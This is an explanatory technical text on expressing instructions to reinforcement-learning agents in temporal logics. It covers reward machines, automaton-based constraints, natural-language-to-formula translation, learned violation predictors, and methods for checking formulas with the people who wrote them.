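The formula p U q ("p until q") requires q to happen, so a robot that wanders forever without touching either the key or the door violates ¬door U key. An owner who only meant "don't use the door without the key" needs the weaker formula (¬door U key) ∨ G ¬door. "Fetch the key before the door" could mean either, so the owner has to choose. Neither formula requires the robot to go to the door afterwards. In the grid, the reward leads it there. Without such a reward, the owner would add ∧ F door.

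Standard LTL describes infinite sequences, but most training episodes end. The finite-trace version, LTLf, applies the same operators to sequences with a last step, so "eventually" means before the episode ends and "always" means until it ends. Some formulas mean something different in LTLf. On an infinite trace, G F door means that the robot returns to the door again and again, but on a finite trace it only means that the robot is at the door at the last step.

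Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds measured quantities and time limits. "Stay more than half a metre from the puddle, and get within 10 centimetres of the key in ten seconds" becomes

G (d_puddle > 0.5) ∧ F_[0,10] (d_key < 0.1)

where each d is a distance in metres. STL also has a score, called robustness, for how clearly a trace satisfies a formula. In the definition that Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) use in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, the statement d > b scores d − b, "and" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" therefore takes the lowest score over the interval and "eventually" the highest. If the robot comes no closer than 0.7 metres to the puddle, the first part scores 0.2. If it gets within 0.04 metres of the key in time, the second part scores 0.06, and so does the whole formula. A positive score means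 that the robot has obeyed.

None of these languages can correct a wrong label. If the robot's camera mistakes a coin for the key, the formula counts as satisfied. Somebody usually has to program the labelling function separately, and Olivieri and colleagues argue that this makes errors likely and the formulas harder to interpret. In their version of LTLf, the owner writes conditions such as (x − x_a)² + (y − y_a)² < r² directly in the formula, and a general-purpose solver checks them at each step. The full language is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always determine whether a formula is satisfiable, so they leave out the operators that compare a variable's present value with its next one.

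### From a sentence to a product MDP

For the key, the translation takes five steps.

1. The owner says "fetch the key before the door".
2. The owner picks the facts that matter, here "key" and "door", and the labelling function says where they hold.
3. The owner writes the formula ¬door U key. (A language model can suggest one, but someone still has to check it.)
4. Standard software converts the formula into an automaton. This one has three states: "waiting" (neither key nor door so far), "met" (the key came first) and "broken" (the door came first).
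5. The designer adds the automaton's state to the robot's state. The result is the product MDP.

The automaton starts in "waiting" and moves according to the label of each cell the robot enters:

| Automaton state | Empty label | Key | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | waiting | met | broken |
| met | met | met | met |
| broken | broken | broken | broken |

If δ is the function in this table, the transition probabilities of the product are

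Pr((s′, q′) | (s, q), a) = Pr(s′ | s, a) if q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and 0 otherwise.

The robot moves as before, and the automaton updates its state based on the cell the robot enters. Moving right from the cell next to the door now leads to (door, broken) if the automaton was in "waiting" and to (door, met) if it was in "met". These are different states, so the owner can reward one and not the other, or block the move only when the automaton is in "waiting". The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the Markov property holds again and ordinary Q-learning works.

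The product has 16 × 3 = 48 pairs of cell and automaton state, but the robot can reach only 31:

- 14 with "waiting": every cell except the key and the door, because entering either one changes the automaton's state
- 16 with "met"
- 1 with "broken": the door, where the episode ends

When the floor colour is ignored, the table of action values grows from 64 entries to 124. Obeying the instruction takes no extra moves from the usual start.

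The strong and weak readings of the sentence use this same automaton and differ only in which states count as success. If the episode reaches its time limit in the "waiting" state, the robot has failed under the strong reading but obeyed under the weak one.

Longer instructions can require many more automaton states. To collect ten objects in any order, the robot has to remember which ones it already has, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Kan, 2026) avoids building the automaton in advance by using LTL progression, which rewrites the formula after every step so that only the unfinished part remains. An empty cell leaves ¬door U key unchanged, the key turns it into "true", and the door turns it into "false". These three formulas correspond to the three automaton states.

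### Turning the automaton's state into guidance

The product MDP tells the robot where it stands with respect to the instruction but doesn't yet make it obey. Shields can enforce a temporal formula by blocking actions, and the same formula can serve as advice that guides exploration. Researchers have developed four other approaches, which differ mainly in what the automaton sends to the learner:

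| Approach | Output | While waiting for the key | After the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | a reward | the door pays 0 | the door pays 1 |
| Restraining bolt | extra reward, from a separate device | no bonus yet | a bonus for obeying |
| Formal language constraint | a cost or a ban | the door costs 1, or is off limits | the door is free |
| Option machine | a list of permitted multi-step actions | "go to the key" | "go to the door" |

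**Reward machines.** Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced reward machines in 2018. A reward machine has a set of states U, an initial state u₀, a function δ_u that determines the next state based on the current labels, and a function δ_r that assigns a reward function to each transition. The designer can draw the machine directly or derive it from a formula.

Because the agent can simulate the machine, it can learn several things from one move. If the robot moves between two empty cells while waiting, it can also calculate what the same move would have earned in "met" and update that entry. Olivieri and colleagues combined this method with hindsight experience replay, which treats the place an agent reached as if it had been the goal, so that the agent also learns from failed attempts. In the harder of their simulated parking tasks, only the agent trained with both methods learned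 a successful policy.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues tested a reward machine on nearly the same task as the one in the grid. An agent had to pick up a key and open a door, in rooms from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 cells. They trained the agent five times with the machine and five times without it. In the largest room, the agents with the machine averaged a reward of 0.979 (the maximum is just under 1) and 27 steps, while those without it averaged 0.197 and 926 steps. The spread of the results suggests that one of the five agents without the machine did about as well as those with it and the other four failed completely. In the 7 by 7 room, both versions did equally well, so the machine mainly made learning more reliable. The machine also attached rewards to its transitions, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of memory from the benefit of rewarding progress.

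Rewarding progress can lead an agent to stop partway. In a second task, a cart had to balance a pole while moving to a region on the left and then to one on the right. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching the left region and 10 in the right one. Some agents stayed on the left and kept earning 2 points per step. The researchers added a second machine that ended the episode if the cart stayed on the left for 300 steps. All ten training runs then reached a total of about 3,000, whereas some earlier runs had stalled at around 800.

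Giuseppe De Giacomo and colleagues proposed restraining bolts in 2019 for cases where the agent and its supervisor perceive different things. The bolt evaluates its LTLf formulas on its own features of the world, which the agent need not observe. If the grid robot couldn't detect the key, a bolt could track it with a ceiling camera and send the robot only the automaton's state and any extra reward. The robot would learn to behave differently in the "waiting" and "met" states without representing the key. A bolt of this kind restrains the agent only through reward, so a large enough reward elsewhere could outweigh it.

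**Formal language constraints.** *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) keeps the instruction separate from the reward. One function translates each transition (s, a, s′) into a symbol, a second moves an automaton according to that symbol, and a third assigns a cost to the state the automaton reaches. The agent also receives the automaton's state as an input.

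Since the symbols can stand for actions as well as states, the method can forbid patterns of behaviour. One constraint bans "dithering", which means moving left, right, left, right or the reverse. Another bans moving in the same direction four times in a row. In the Atari game Breakout, a third limits how far the paddle may be from the ball. Quint and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward for each violation and tried several sizes of penalty. The table compares an unconstrained agent with the constrained version that had the fewest violations:

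| Game and banned behaviour | Violations per 100 steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, four moves in one direction | 13.59 → 0.45 | 272 → 297 |
| Breakout, paddle far from ball | 13.40 → 6.15 | 272 → 315 |
| Seaquest, four moves in one direction | 9.74 → 2.71 | 2,250 → 1,859 |
| Seaquest, dithering | 1.61 → 0.08 | 2,250 → 1,609 |
| Space Invaders, four moves in one direction | 10.88 → 5.39 | 605 → 599 |
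| Space Invaders, dithering | 0.53 → 0.00 | 605 → 595 |

Staying near the ball is good play in Breakout, which probably explains why that constraint raised the score. The Seaquest constraints seem to have ruled out some useful moves.

In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, the results depended heavily on the size of the penalty. An unconstrained running robot dithered with its joints 83 times per episode and earned a reward of 1,555. As the penalty grew, violations fell steadily to 17, but the reward first rose to 2,524 and then dropped to 639. At the highest reward, the robot still had 62 violations per episode. For a simulated arm, a moderate penalty eliminated violations and slightly improved the reward.

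Quint and colleagues also tried a strict version for Atari. Before each action, the program checked which state the automaton would enter, and if that meant a violation, it substituted the agent's next-best action. This prevented all violations, because these constraints always leave some action available. But agents trained with the block didn't necessarily learn to follow the constraints. When the researchers removed the block after training, the Space Invaders agent broke the four-moves rule 14.6 times per 100 steps, more often than an agent that had never been constrained.

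A further experiment tested what the agent gains from seeing the automaton's state. Across 12 simulated navigation tasks, agents that saw the state accumulated less cost during training on 11 and finished with a higher return on seven. The automaton in this experiment only sorted the current distance to the nearest hazard into ten bands, so the improvement came from a clearer description of the danger, not from memory.

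**Option machines.** An instruction can also describe a plan without fully defining success. For example, a cook can follow every step of a pie recipe and still produce a bad pie. *Reinforcement Learning with Option Machines*, by Den Hengst, François-Lavet and colleagues, uses this recipe as an example: mix until smooth, fill the plate, bake until golden, then add a home-made topping or one from the pantry.

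The paper represents instructions about order, history and time as finite-state transducers, which are automata that produce an output at each step. The output is the set of options, or multi-step actions, that the agent may use. In a recipe, for example, "mix" is the only permitted option until the mixture is smooth, and near the end the agent can choose between two toppings. The agent learns how to mix from the environment's reward, not from the instruction, and can then use the same skill in other recipes. If several options run before the automaton changes state, the algorithm trains only the last of them on that stretch of experience.

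The researchers compared option machines with "policy sketches", an earlier method that gives the agent a sequence of subtasks but leaves it to learn when each one is finished. They trained each skill separately and then tested new combinations without further training. In a crafting game where following the instructions was enough to succeed, option machines earned an average reward of 0.90, against 0.03 for sketches. In a maze where the instructions said "go through a door" but not which one, the figures were 0.60 and 0.09. When the agents instead learned the skills by training on other complete tasks, the advantage in the maze almost disappeared (0.54 against 0.49).

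Reward machines did about as well as option machines on single crafting tasks but failed when one agent had to learn many maze tasks. Reward machines assume that the instruction completely defines the task, which wasn't true in the maze. A bonus for each completed step of the instruction helped in the crafting game, but results in the maze were best without it.

### Recent systems

Three recent systems deal with weaknesses of these methods: poor obedience in continuous environments, the need to retrain for every new formula, and deadlines.

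Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, use the automaton to divide an instruction into stages. They first find the automaton states from which success is no longer possible, such as "broken". In every other state, the robot must avoid the labels that lead to these dead ends, and the labels that lead onward are its subgoals. For "no door until the key, then go to the door", the robot's subgoal in "waiting" is the key, and it must avoid the door. In "met", its subgoal is the door, and it has nothing left to avoid.

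The agent learns one function that estimates the future reward of each action and another that predicts the worst safety value that will follow, which is negative if a violation will occur. It picks the action with the highest expected reward among those with a positive safety prediction. Hindsight experience replay helps the agent learn from failed attempts to reach a subgoal.

One test, which has almost the same form as the key instruction, requires the robot to avoid a region until it reaches the first goal and then go to the second. After 5 million training steps, the system succeeded in 60% of episodes with a simple point robot, 97.5% with a quadcopter and 87.5% with a four-legged robot. A reward machine succeeded in 2.5%, 0% and 0%, and a third method, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal, never succeeded. The 60% is probably an average of three training runs that always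 succeeded and two that never did, since that would fit the spread in the results.

Removing either addition greatly reduced success. Without hindsight replay, average success over four of the five task types fell from 91.5% to 12.9%. When the researchers replaced the worst safety value with the usual sum of costs, success on the tasks with something to avoid fell from 75.4% to 4.6%. They also trained a policy for a robot arm to visit three points in a cabinet without touching the wall or the table. It succeeded in all 16 simulated trials, and they then ran it on the real arm. However, the safety predictions start out untrained, so the agent can break the instruction while learning, which is acceptable in simulation but may not be on a real machine.

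In *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations*, Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate (2025) train a single agent to follow formulas that did not appear in training. Given a new formula, the program builds the automaton, lists the paths through it that lead to success, and describes each step with two short conditions, one to bring about and one to avoid. The agent picks the path it estimates it is most likely to complete, and the process repeats whenever the automaton changes state.

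The short conditions help when several facts can hold at once. With four facts a, b, c and d, an automaton might move to its next state for any of the label sets {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. DeepLTL, an earlier system, treats these as separate cases. The new system represents them all as "a and not c", so an agent that already knows how to achieve a and avoid c can combine those skills.

The researchers tested this on a chessboard where the agent was a white king and the facts included "attacked by the queen" and "attacked by the rook". On one set of tasks with a definite end, the agent succeeded 82.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for DeepLTL. On a set of tasks that go on indefinitely, it succeeded 86.0% of the time, compared with 40.0% for DeepLTL, although results varied widely between training runs. DeepLTL did slightly better on two of the ten task sets. The owner doesn't have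 to retrain an agent like this for every instruction, but even at its best it occasionally fails, so giving it a formula doesn't guarantee that it will comply.

Deadlines require memory of elapsed time. On the grid, "fetch the key within ten moves" requires ten "waiting" states, one for each number of moves already used. If time is continuous, no finite number of states is enough. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) describes a machine that stores clock readings instead. Whenever an event starts a new deadline, the machine adds an entry with a clock set to zero. The agent receives the list of entries as part of its state.

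The tests used five simulated control problems. The agent had to move an object or a robot hand to the right, then to the left, without going too far in either direction. In the harder version, it also had to return to the centre within 30 steps of each visit. The other agents received the last 5, 50 or 500 observations, or used a recurrent neural network to summarise the past. Without the deadline, the agent with the machine reached a 100% success rate on nearly all the problems, and the other agents were competitive on one. With the deadline, its success rate was still at or near 100%, but the other agents did much worse. The other agents were also trained on a different reward, the robustness score, so memory alone may not explain their poor results.

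The list of clocks can grow without limit if deadlines keep overlapping. Bozkurt and colleagues cap it at 50 entries and count a longer list as a failure, so the agent may get no credit for obeying an instruction that creates too many obligations at once.

### Limits on what an agent can learn

A robot that hasn't reached the door after a million moves has neither satisfied nor violated F door, because it might still get there. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) calls such objectives "infinite-horizon" because deciding whether a run satisfies them can require looking at infinitely many steps. The paper proves that learning them is intractable in a standard framework called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). A PAC learner must find a nearly optimal policy with high probability, within a limit on experience set in advance by the size of the problem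 and the accuracy required.

To see why this fails, suppose the door is stuck and has two handles. One opens the door with a small probability p on each try, and the other never does. A robot that keeps trying the first handle will eventually get through with probability 1, however small p is, while one that keeps trying the second never will. If p is one in a million and the robot tries each handle 1,000 times, there is about a 0.1% chance that the door has opened. Otherwise, the robot has to guess between a perfect policy and a useless one. More tries would work for this p, but p could also be one in a billion, and the size of the problem doesn't set a lower limit on it.

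A time limit removes the difficulty. If the instruction is "reach the door within 100 moves", the first handle has only about a 0.0001 chance of success, so choosing the wrong one hardly matters. If p is large enough to matter within 100 moves, the robot can discover it in a reasonable number of tries. Discounting has a similar effect. With γ = 0.99, success on the k-th try counts as 0.99ᵏ, and the first handle is worth only about 0.0001. Michael Littman and colleagues argued for a discounted version of LTL in 2017 partly for this reason.

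Both changes also alter the instruction. Suppose one route to the door takes 100 moves and always works, and another takes 10 moves and fails half the time. The first better satisfies "eventually reach the door". But with γ = 0.99, the first has a value of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the second has a value of 0.5 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.45, so the robot takes the second.

Safety instructions have the same problem. If the robot has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping into the puddle on each move, it will certainly get wet if it keeps walking forever, but the risk in an episode of 100 moves is only about 1 in 10,000. A robot can therefore learn to satisfy "never during this episode" to a known accuracy, but it generally can't do this for "never" without a time limit.

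Extra knowledge about the environment can also restore the guarantee. If the owner knows that a working handle opens the door at least 1% of the time, 500 tries are enough to find out whether a handle works with 99% confidence. On the grid, where moves always have the same result, one try of each move is enough. Without such knowledge, researchers have to settle for weaker guarantees. Manganaris and colleagues prove that their method converges to an optimal policy for problems with finitely many states and actions, but not how long that takes. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest possible return satisfies the formula with probability 1, but this doesn't guarantee that training will find such a policy.

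### Choosing a language

More expressive languages tend to need more memory, weaken the guarantees and make mistakes harder to spot, so it makes sense to use the weakest one that can express the instruction. The robot needs memory if two histories can end in the same state but the instruction could require different behaviour from then on. Histories after which the instruction requires the same behaviour form a group, and the automaton needs one state for each group. "Key before door" has three groups. For "never enter the puddle", a robot that has stayed dry only needs to know which cell it is in.

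The owner can go down this list and stop at the first row that fits:

| What determines obedience | Weakest sufficient form |
|---|---|
| The current state and action | an action mask or a penalty |
| The order of events in an episode that ends | an LTLf formula or a small hand-drawn automaton |
| A deadline of a few steps | the same, with a counter |
| Deadlines in continuous time, or how narrowly the agent obeys | STL |
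| Behaviour that must continue forever | full LTL |

An instruction doesn't need STL just because it includes a distance. "Stay half a metre from the puddle" needs only a label that marks when the robot is too close, unless the owner also cares how much room the robot leaves.

The right row also depends on what the state contains. If the designer had included "has the key" in the robot's state from the beginning, the weak reading of "fetch the key before the door" would belong in the first row. The owner could block the two moves that enter the door in every state where the robot lacks the key.

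## Turning everyday language into a formal instruction and checking it

Most robot owners can't write a formula such as ¬door U key, and those who can will sometimes write the wrong one. Researchers have tried two ways of starting from an ordinary sentence. One translates the sentence into a formula, which a person can read and software can analyse. The other skips the formula and trains a model to predict, from the sentence and the robot's behaviour, whether the robot has broken the rule. Both depend on grounding, which means tying the sentence's words to states and actions the robot can recognise.

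### Translating a sentence into a formula

English, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, divide the work into four steps. For "don't go to the door until you have the key", they are:

1. Lifting: find the phrases that state facts and replace them with placeholders. This gives "not A until B", where A is "go to the door" and B is "you have the key".
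2. Translation: turn the lifted sentence into logic, here ¬A U B.
3. Grounding: match each placeholder to a label. A becomes "door" and B becomes "key".
4. Verification: test the finished formula on sample traces.

Translation and grounding can fail separately. For the instruction "never enter the puddle", F ¬puddle has the wrong logic, because it is true as soon as the robot stands on any dry cell. G ¬water has the right logic, but the grid has no label called "water". If the software treats an unknown label as false everywhere, every walk satisfies this formula, including one through the puddle. A program can catch this mistake by comparing the names in the formula with the list of labels, but the comparison would miss G ¬door, which uses a real label for the wrong thing.

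A language model (a program trained on text to predict what comes next) now usually does the translation. Its prompt contains the sentence, often the available labels, and perhaps a few example pairs of sentences and formulas. *LTLGuard* (2026) adds two aids for small models. A grammar restricts what the model can write next so that the formula stays well formed, and a search adds examples that resemble the sentence. Using both tended to work best for getting the meaning right, especially with models that knew little temporal logic. The grammar alone does not guarantee the right meaning, since F ¬puddle and G ¬water are both well formed.

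English and colleagues found that earlier systems were good at lifting and translation but much worse at grounding, which means matching words to labels. Many older tests hid this weakness by supplying the correct matches in advance. The new tests are set in a warehouse, at traffic lights and on a rescue mission. In the warehouse, a system must recognise that a "glass for alcoholic beverage" is the object labelled wine_glass. The rescue robot has an action called "avoid", which a system could misread because the word usually signals "never".

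*NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) reports a similar weakness. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, produced a formula with the right meaning for 8.3% of sentences when given no examples and 14.7% when given five. Its most common mistake was using labels that didn't match the ones provided or inventing new ones. The examples raised the share of well-formed formulas from 67.4% to 78.2%, so they mostly taught the model the format.

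Newer models do better, but they still make many mistakes when a sentence contains times and quantities. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, trained a small model to write signal temporal logic. An aviation requirement might mention half an hour, 10,000 feet and 200 knots, while the aircraft's signals are in seconds, metres and metres per second. The formula then has to be

F_[0,1800] (altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89)

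The model works through the sentence in steps, calling small programs to convert durations and units and to do arithmetic. During training, it gets credit for an intermediate step only if every earlier step was right, and it gets less credit if the final formula is wrong. This discourages plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong formula.

The researchers tested it on STL-Bench, a collection of 28,880 sentences in English and Chinese, 73% of which need some calculation. The table shows the results for English:

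| Model | Whole formula matches | Operators match | People judge it correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 56% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 33% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 28% | 53% |

In Chinese, ReasonSTL matched the whole formula 47% of the time. Its lead in the first column is mostly due to the scoring, because the automatic test compares each formula with a reference and can reject a correct one that is written differently. When people judged a sample of 100 English cases for meaning, the lead disappeared. ReasonSTL's advantage is therefore that it is small enough to run on the owner's own computer, not that it translates sentences more accurately. On DeepSTL, an older benchmark that needs no calculation, a simpler version of the model reached 81%, compared with 66% for Claude Opus 4.7.

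The "operators match" column ignores names and numbers. ReasonSTL failed even this easier test 44% of the time, so most of its errors were in the logic, not the grounding. This seems to contradict English and colleagues, but their sentences came from only 43 patterns, while STL-Bench nests conditions and time limits more freely. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) supports this explanation. On its 1,475 formulas, language models succeeded less often with longer sentences, larger formulas, more deeply nested temporal operators or automata that needed more states.

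An owner can therefore expect a translation of "never enter the puddle" to have fewer logical mistakes than a translation of a paragraph about deadlines. Grounding is also easier on a grid with three labels than in a warehouse with 80 kinds of object. But if about half the translations of harder sentences are wrong, the owner needs to check each one before giving it to the agent.

### Predicting violations without a formula

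The second approach has developed through three main systems. Each later system handles a wider range of sentences than the one before, but gives the owner less to inspect.

**A mask and a limit.** Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, built HazardWorld, a set of environments where an agent collects rewards while obeying a rule in plain English. They showed crowd workers a picture of the environment and told them what the agent had to avoid, and the workers put the rule into their own words. This produced 984 sentences for a grid world and 2,381 for a simulated robot. There are three kinds of rule:

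- Budgetary rules limit how often something may happen, such as walking on lava at most five times.
- Relational rules set a distance, such as staying more than two steps from water.
- Sequential rules depend on the past, such as not walking on water after walking on grass.

Their agent, POLCO, has two parts. The first, a "constraint interpreter", takes as input the sentence and the 7 by 7 cells around the agent. It produces a mask, with a 1 for each cell the rule concerns and a 0 for the rest, and a threshold, which is the number of violations allowed. In the lava example, the mask marks the lava cells and the threshold is 5. For sequential rules, the interpreter also stores past observations, so it can start marking water once the agent has walked on grass. The second part, the policy network, uses the mask, the threshold and the number of violations so far to choose an action.

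The researchers trained the interpreter first. They let an agent wander at random and compared the interpreter's masks and thresholds with the correct ones. Then they used the mask to calculate costs and trained the policy with an algorithm designed to keep the total cost below the threshold.

The researchers tested POLCO on the 20% of sentences they had held out of training. They also changed the rewards so that picking up a key lost the agent 3 points instead of earning 3. The agent could practise with the new rewards but received no signal when it broke a rule. In the grid world, it broke the rules less and earned more than an agent that received the sentence without a mask or threshold. Across HazardWorld, it earned up to 11 times as much reward and committed up to 1.8 times fewer violations than the other methods. It could also follow several rules at once, because a program can add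 their masks together.

The test sentences were new wordings of existing rules. Training also required the correct mask for each situation, so someone had already defined every rule formally. With POLCO, the owner does not have to translate each new wording but still has to formalise the rules first.

The owner can check the mask fairly easily by laying it over a map and seeing whether the interpreter has marked the puddle. However, each check covers only one sentence and one view, and the interpreter may make a mistake on the next map. With a sequential rule, the mask also depends on a learned memory that the owner can't read.

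**Similarity between a rule and a report.** Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, used ready-made language models, so they didn't need to train an interpreter on correct masks. Their method predicts a cost at each step:

1. GPT-3.5 shortens the owner's rule to its essential meaning.
2. A program uses fixed templates to describe in words what the agent has just observed and done.
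3. A second language model turns the rule and the description into two lists of numbers, called embeddings.
4. The program calculates their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. If the similarity is above a threshold, the cost is 1. Otherwise it is 0.

The threshold was 0.4 in the grid world and 0.55 in a simulated robot task. The researchers also gave the second model extra training on pairs of rules, so that rules against the same thing would have similar embeddings.

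In a HazardWorld grid, this method detected 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its alarms were correct. Without the extra training, it detected 86.6% of violations. Shortening the rule reduced violations from 6.8 to 3.2 per episode on a map with one narrow path through lava. Asking GPT-4 directly whether the agent had broken the rule worked less well than comparing embeddings, although a current model might do better.

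In some tasks, agents trained on predicted costs broke fewer rules than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms made the agents more cautious. This caution is harmless if it only keeps the agent further from lava, but on a narrow route a false alarm could discourage the only safe move.

A rule can also resemble a report that the agent has obeyed it, so similarity doesn't always indicate a violation. "Don't walk on lava" resembles a report that the agent is on lava, which is a violation, but "stay on the grass" resembles a report that the agent is on the grass, which is obedience. The method relies on the first language model to turn rules of the second kind into bans. The owner can read the shortened rule and the description and try the detector on examples, but has no mask showing all the forbidden cells at once.

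The method also evaluates each step separately. The description "The robot is at the door" is the same whether or not the robot fetched the key earlier, unless someone has written a template that mentions the key.

**Matching a rule to a whole trajectory.** *From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this limitation with a system called TTCT, which can handle rules such as "You have 10 health points and lose 3 each time you touch lava; don't die". The agent survives three touches but not the fourth, so whether a touch breaks the rule depends on what came before.

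TTCT learns from pairs of a rule and a trajectory that breaks it at the last step. Separate networks turn the rule and the trajectory into embeddings. Training brings the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushes others apart. It also adjusts the trajectory network so that the match appears only at the last step. For "don't go to the door until you have the key", a path along the bottom and up the right wall should match the rule only when the robot enters the door.

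A cost assigned only when a violation occurs doesn't show which earlier moves led to it. TTCT therefore adds a second component that assigns small costs to earlier steps. In the grid, moving up the right wall without the key might have a small cost, and entering the door would have a cost of 1.

The researchers wrote more than 200 rules for a grid world and a simulated robot, and trained agents with three algorithms. Agents that used TTCT's costs broke the rules up to four times less often than agents that used a hand-written test for violations, while earning similar rewards. When the researchers removed the small costs that TTCT assigns before a violation, both sets of agents did about equally well. The improvement therefore came from spreading the cost over the trajectory, not from detecting violations more accurately than the hand-written test. A hand-written automaton could also supply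 early warnings, but the researchers didn't compare TTCT with one.

Without further training, TTCT also worked in a new grid world with different hazards, where violations were about as rare as with hand-written costs. Some violations occurred in every experiment.

The small costs are the hardest part to check. During training, they only have to add up to a total that another part of the system predicts from the rule, and nothing compares them with the actual danger of a step. If the robot avoids the right wall, the owner can't easily tell whether TTCT has found a real risk or a coincidence in its training data.

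| Method | What it produces | What the owner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | a formula | all possible walks, using software and a map |
| POLCO | a mask and a threshold | the marked cells in one view at a time |
| Lou and colleagues | a shortened rule and a cost of 0 or 1 per step | the wording, and the cost of sample steps |
| TTCT | a cost between 0 and 1 per step | whether sample walks count as violations |

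A formula is the better choice when a rule must hold and the owner can name the relevant facts. Learned predictors are more attractive when people phrase rules in many ways and an occasional mistake is tolerable, but they still need grounding. In all these experiments, the agent's observations already encoded the relevant objects, so none of the systems had to find lava in a camera image.

### Gestures and other signals

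A gesture may not have a fixed meaning. In an example from Pradyot's thesis, someone is looking for the key to a cupboard and a friend points to a heavy paperweight. The friend could mean "look for the key near it" or "break the lock with it".

The thesis's sorting robot, which treated pointing either as a command or as a hint about where to look, learned both interpretations as Markov logic networks. Such a network is a list of logical formulas with weights. A situation that violates a formula with a positive weight becomes less likely but not impossible:

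Pr(x) ∝ exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(x))

Here nᵢ(x) is the number of cases in situation x where formula i is true, and wᵢ is that formula's weight. The robot learned from its instructions to take an object to a basket of the same colour. The researchers then replaced one of the colours every 200 episodes. An ordinary Q-learner got much worse after each change, but the instructed robot kept doing well because its rule didn't refer to specific colours.

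These formulas are easier to read than the weights of a neural network, but they can still be confusing. The robot's rule about baskets appears as "not carrying the object, or the colours differ, or not going to the basket", with a weight of −15.6. The negative weight reverses the meaning, so the robot prefers to go to the matching basket. The weights of the other formulas also affect what it does, so one formula isn't enough to predict its behaviour.

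### How well people judge formulas

The obvious way to check a translation is to show the formula to the person who gave the instruction. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether 62 adults, some with a background in formal methods, could check formulas this way. Each participant saw 30 combinations of a map and a formula from a game of capture the flag. They had to decide whether every plan allowed by the formula would win, some allowed plans would lose, or no plan could satisfy the formula.

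On average, people were right 45% of the time. Half the formulas were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. People usually approved valid formulas, but they also usually approved formulas that allowed a loss, which is more dangerous than rejecting a valid one.

Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly. Presenting the formula as indented English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described temporal formulas as interpretable. None of the papers had tested this claim on anyone other than its own authors.

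The task was harder than reading ¬door U key. The formulas had between 17 and 49 symbols, and people had to consider every possible plan as well as the rules of the game. An earlier study by Ben Greenman and colleagues, which Siu and colleagues review, gave simpler tasks to people with some training in temporal logic. The participants made many mistakes when translating English into formulas, often with "eventually" and "until", but tended to do well when translating formulas into English. People may therefore understand a short formula without seeing everything it permits. It makes sense to ask them about particular walks instead, and let software work out the consequences.

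### Checking an instruction with its author

"Don't go to the door until you have the key" has the same two readings as "fetch the key before the door":

- strong: ¬door U key
- weak: (¬door U key) ∨ G ¬door

A program can first turn each formula back into English. It should work only from the formula, because a language model that sees the original sentence may repeat it. The strong formula becomes "the robot must get the key, and must not be at the door before then". The weak one becomes "the robot must not be at the door before it gets the key, but it doesn't have to get the key". The owner may spot the difference immediately, but the results for indented English suggest that we shouldn't rely on this.

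The next step is to show the owner some walks. English and colleagues include a satisfying and a violating trace with every sentence in their benchmark, and a system could use such examples to test its own translations. Here, the obvious examples aren't enough:

| Walk | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| up the left wall to the key, then along the top to the door | obeys | obeys |
| along the bottom, then up the right wall to the door | violates | violates |
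| back and forth along the bottom until time runs out | violates | obeys |

Both formulas give the same result on the first two walks, so only the third can show the owner which is right. Software can find such a walk by searching for one that leaves the automaton in "waiting", a state that only the weak reading counts as success. If the owner accepts the third walk, the weak formula is the right one.

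Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, turned this idea into a general method. The owner only has to say whether each walk is acceptable:

1. The program lists all formulas up to a certain size that agree with the owner's answers so far.
2. It takes one of the smallest as its current guess and picks a rival.
3. It searches for a walk that one formula accepts and the other rejects. If there is none, the two are equivalent and it drops the rival.
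4. Otherwise, it asks the owner about the walk and removes every formula that disagrees with the answer.
5. It repeats this until no remaining rival differs from its guess.

Each answer eliminates either the guess or the rival, and often other formulas too, so the process must end. Roy and Huang tested the method on 36 formulas, with a program answering in the owner's place. The method found the right formula, or an equivalent one, in all 180 runs. When any sequence of events was possible, it needed 16.2 answers on average, including ten at the start about randomly chosen walks. In four simulated environments, where questions were limited to possible walks, it needed 12.5 on average. The longest formulas took up to 32 answers.

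Choosing the walks carefully mattered. A version of the program that asked fewer questions compared its guess with only three rivals and often stopped too early. In the simulated environments, 60 random walks exposed only 3 of 135 wrong formulas, and 300 exposed only 21. An owner who watches a robot wander for an hour may therefore learn little about whether its formula is right.

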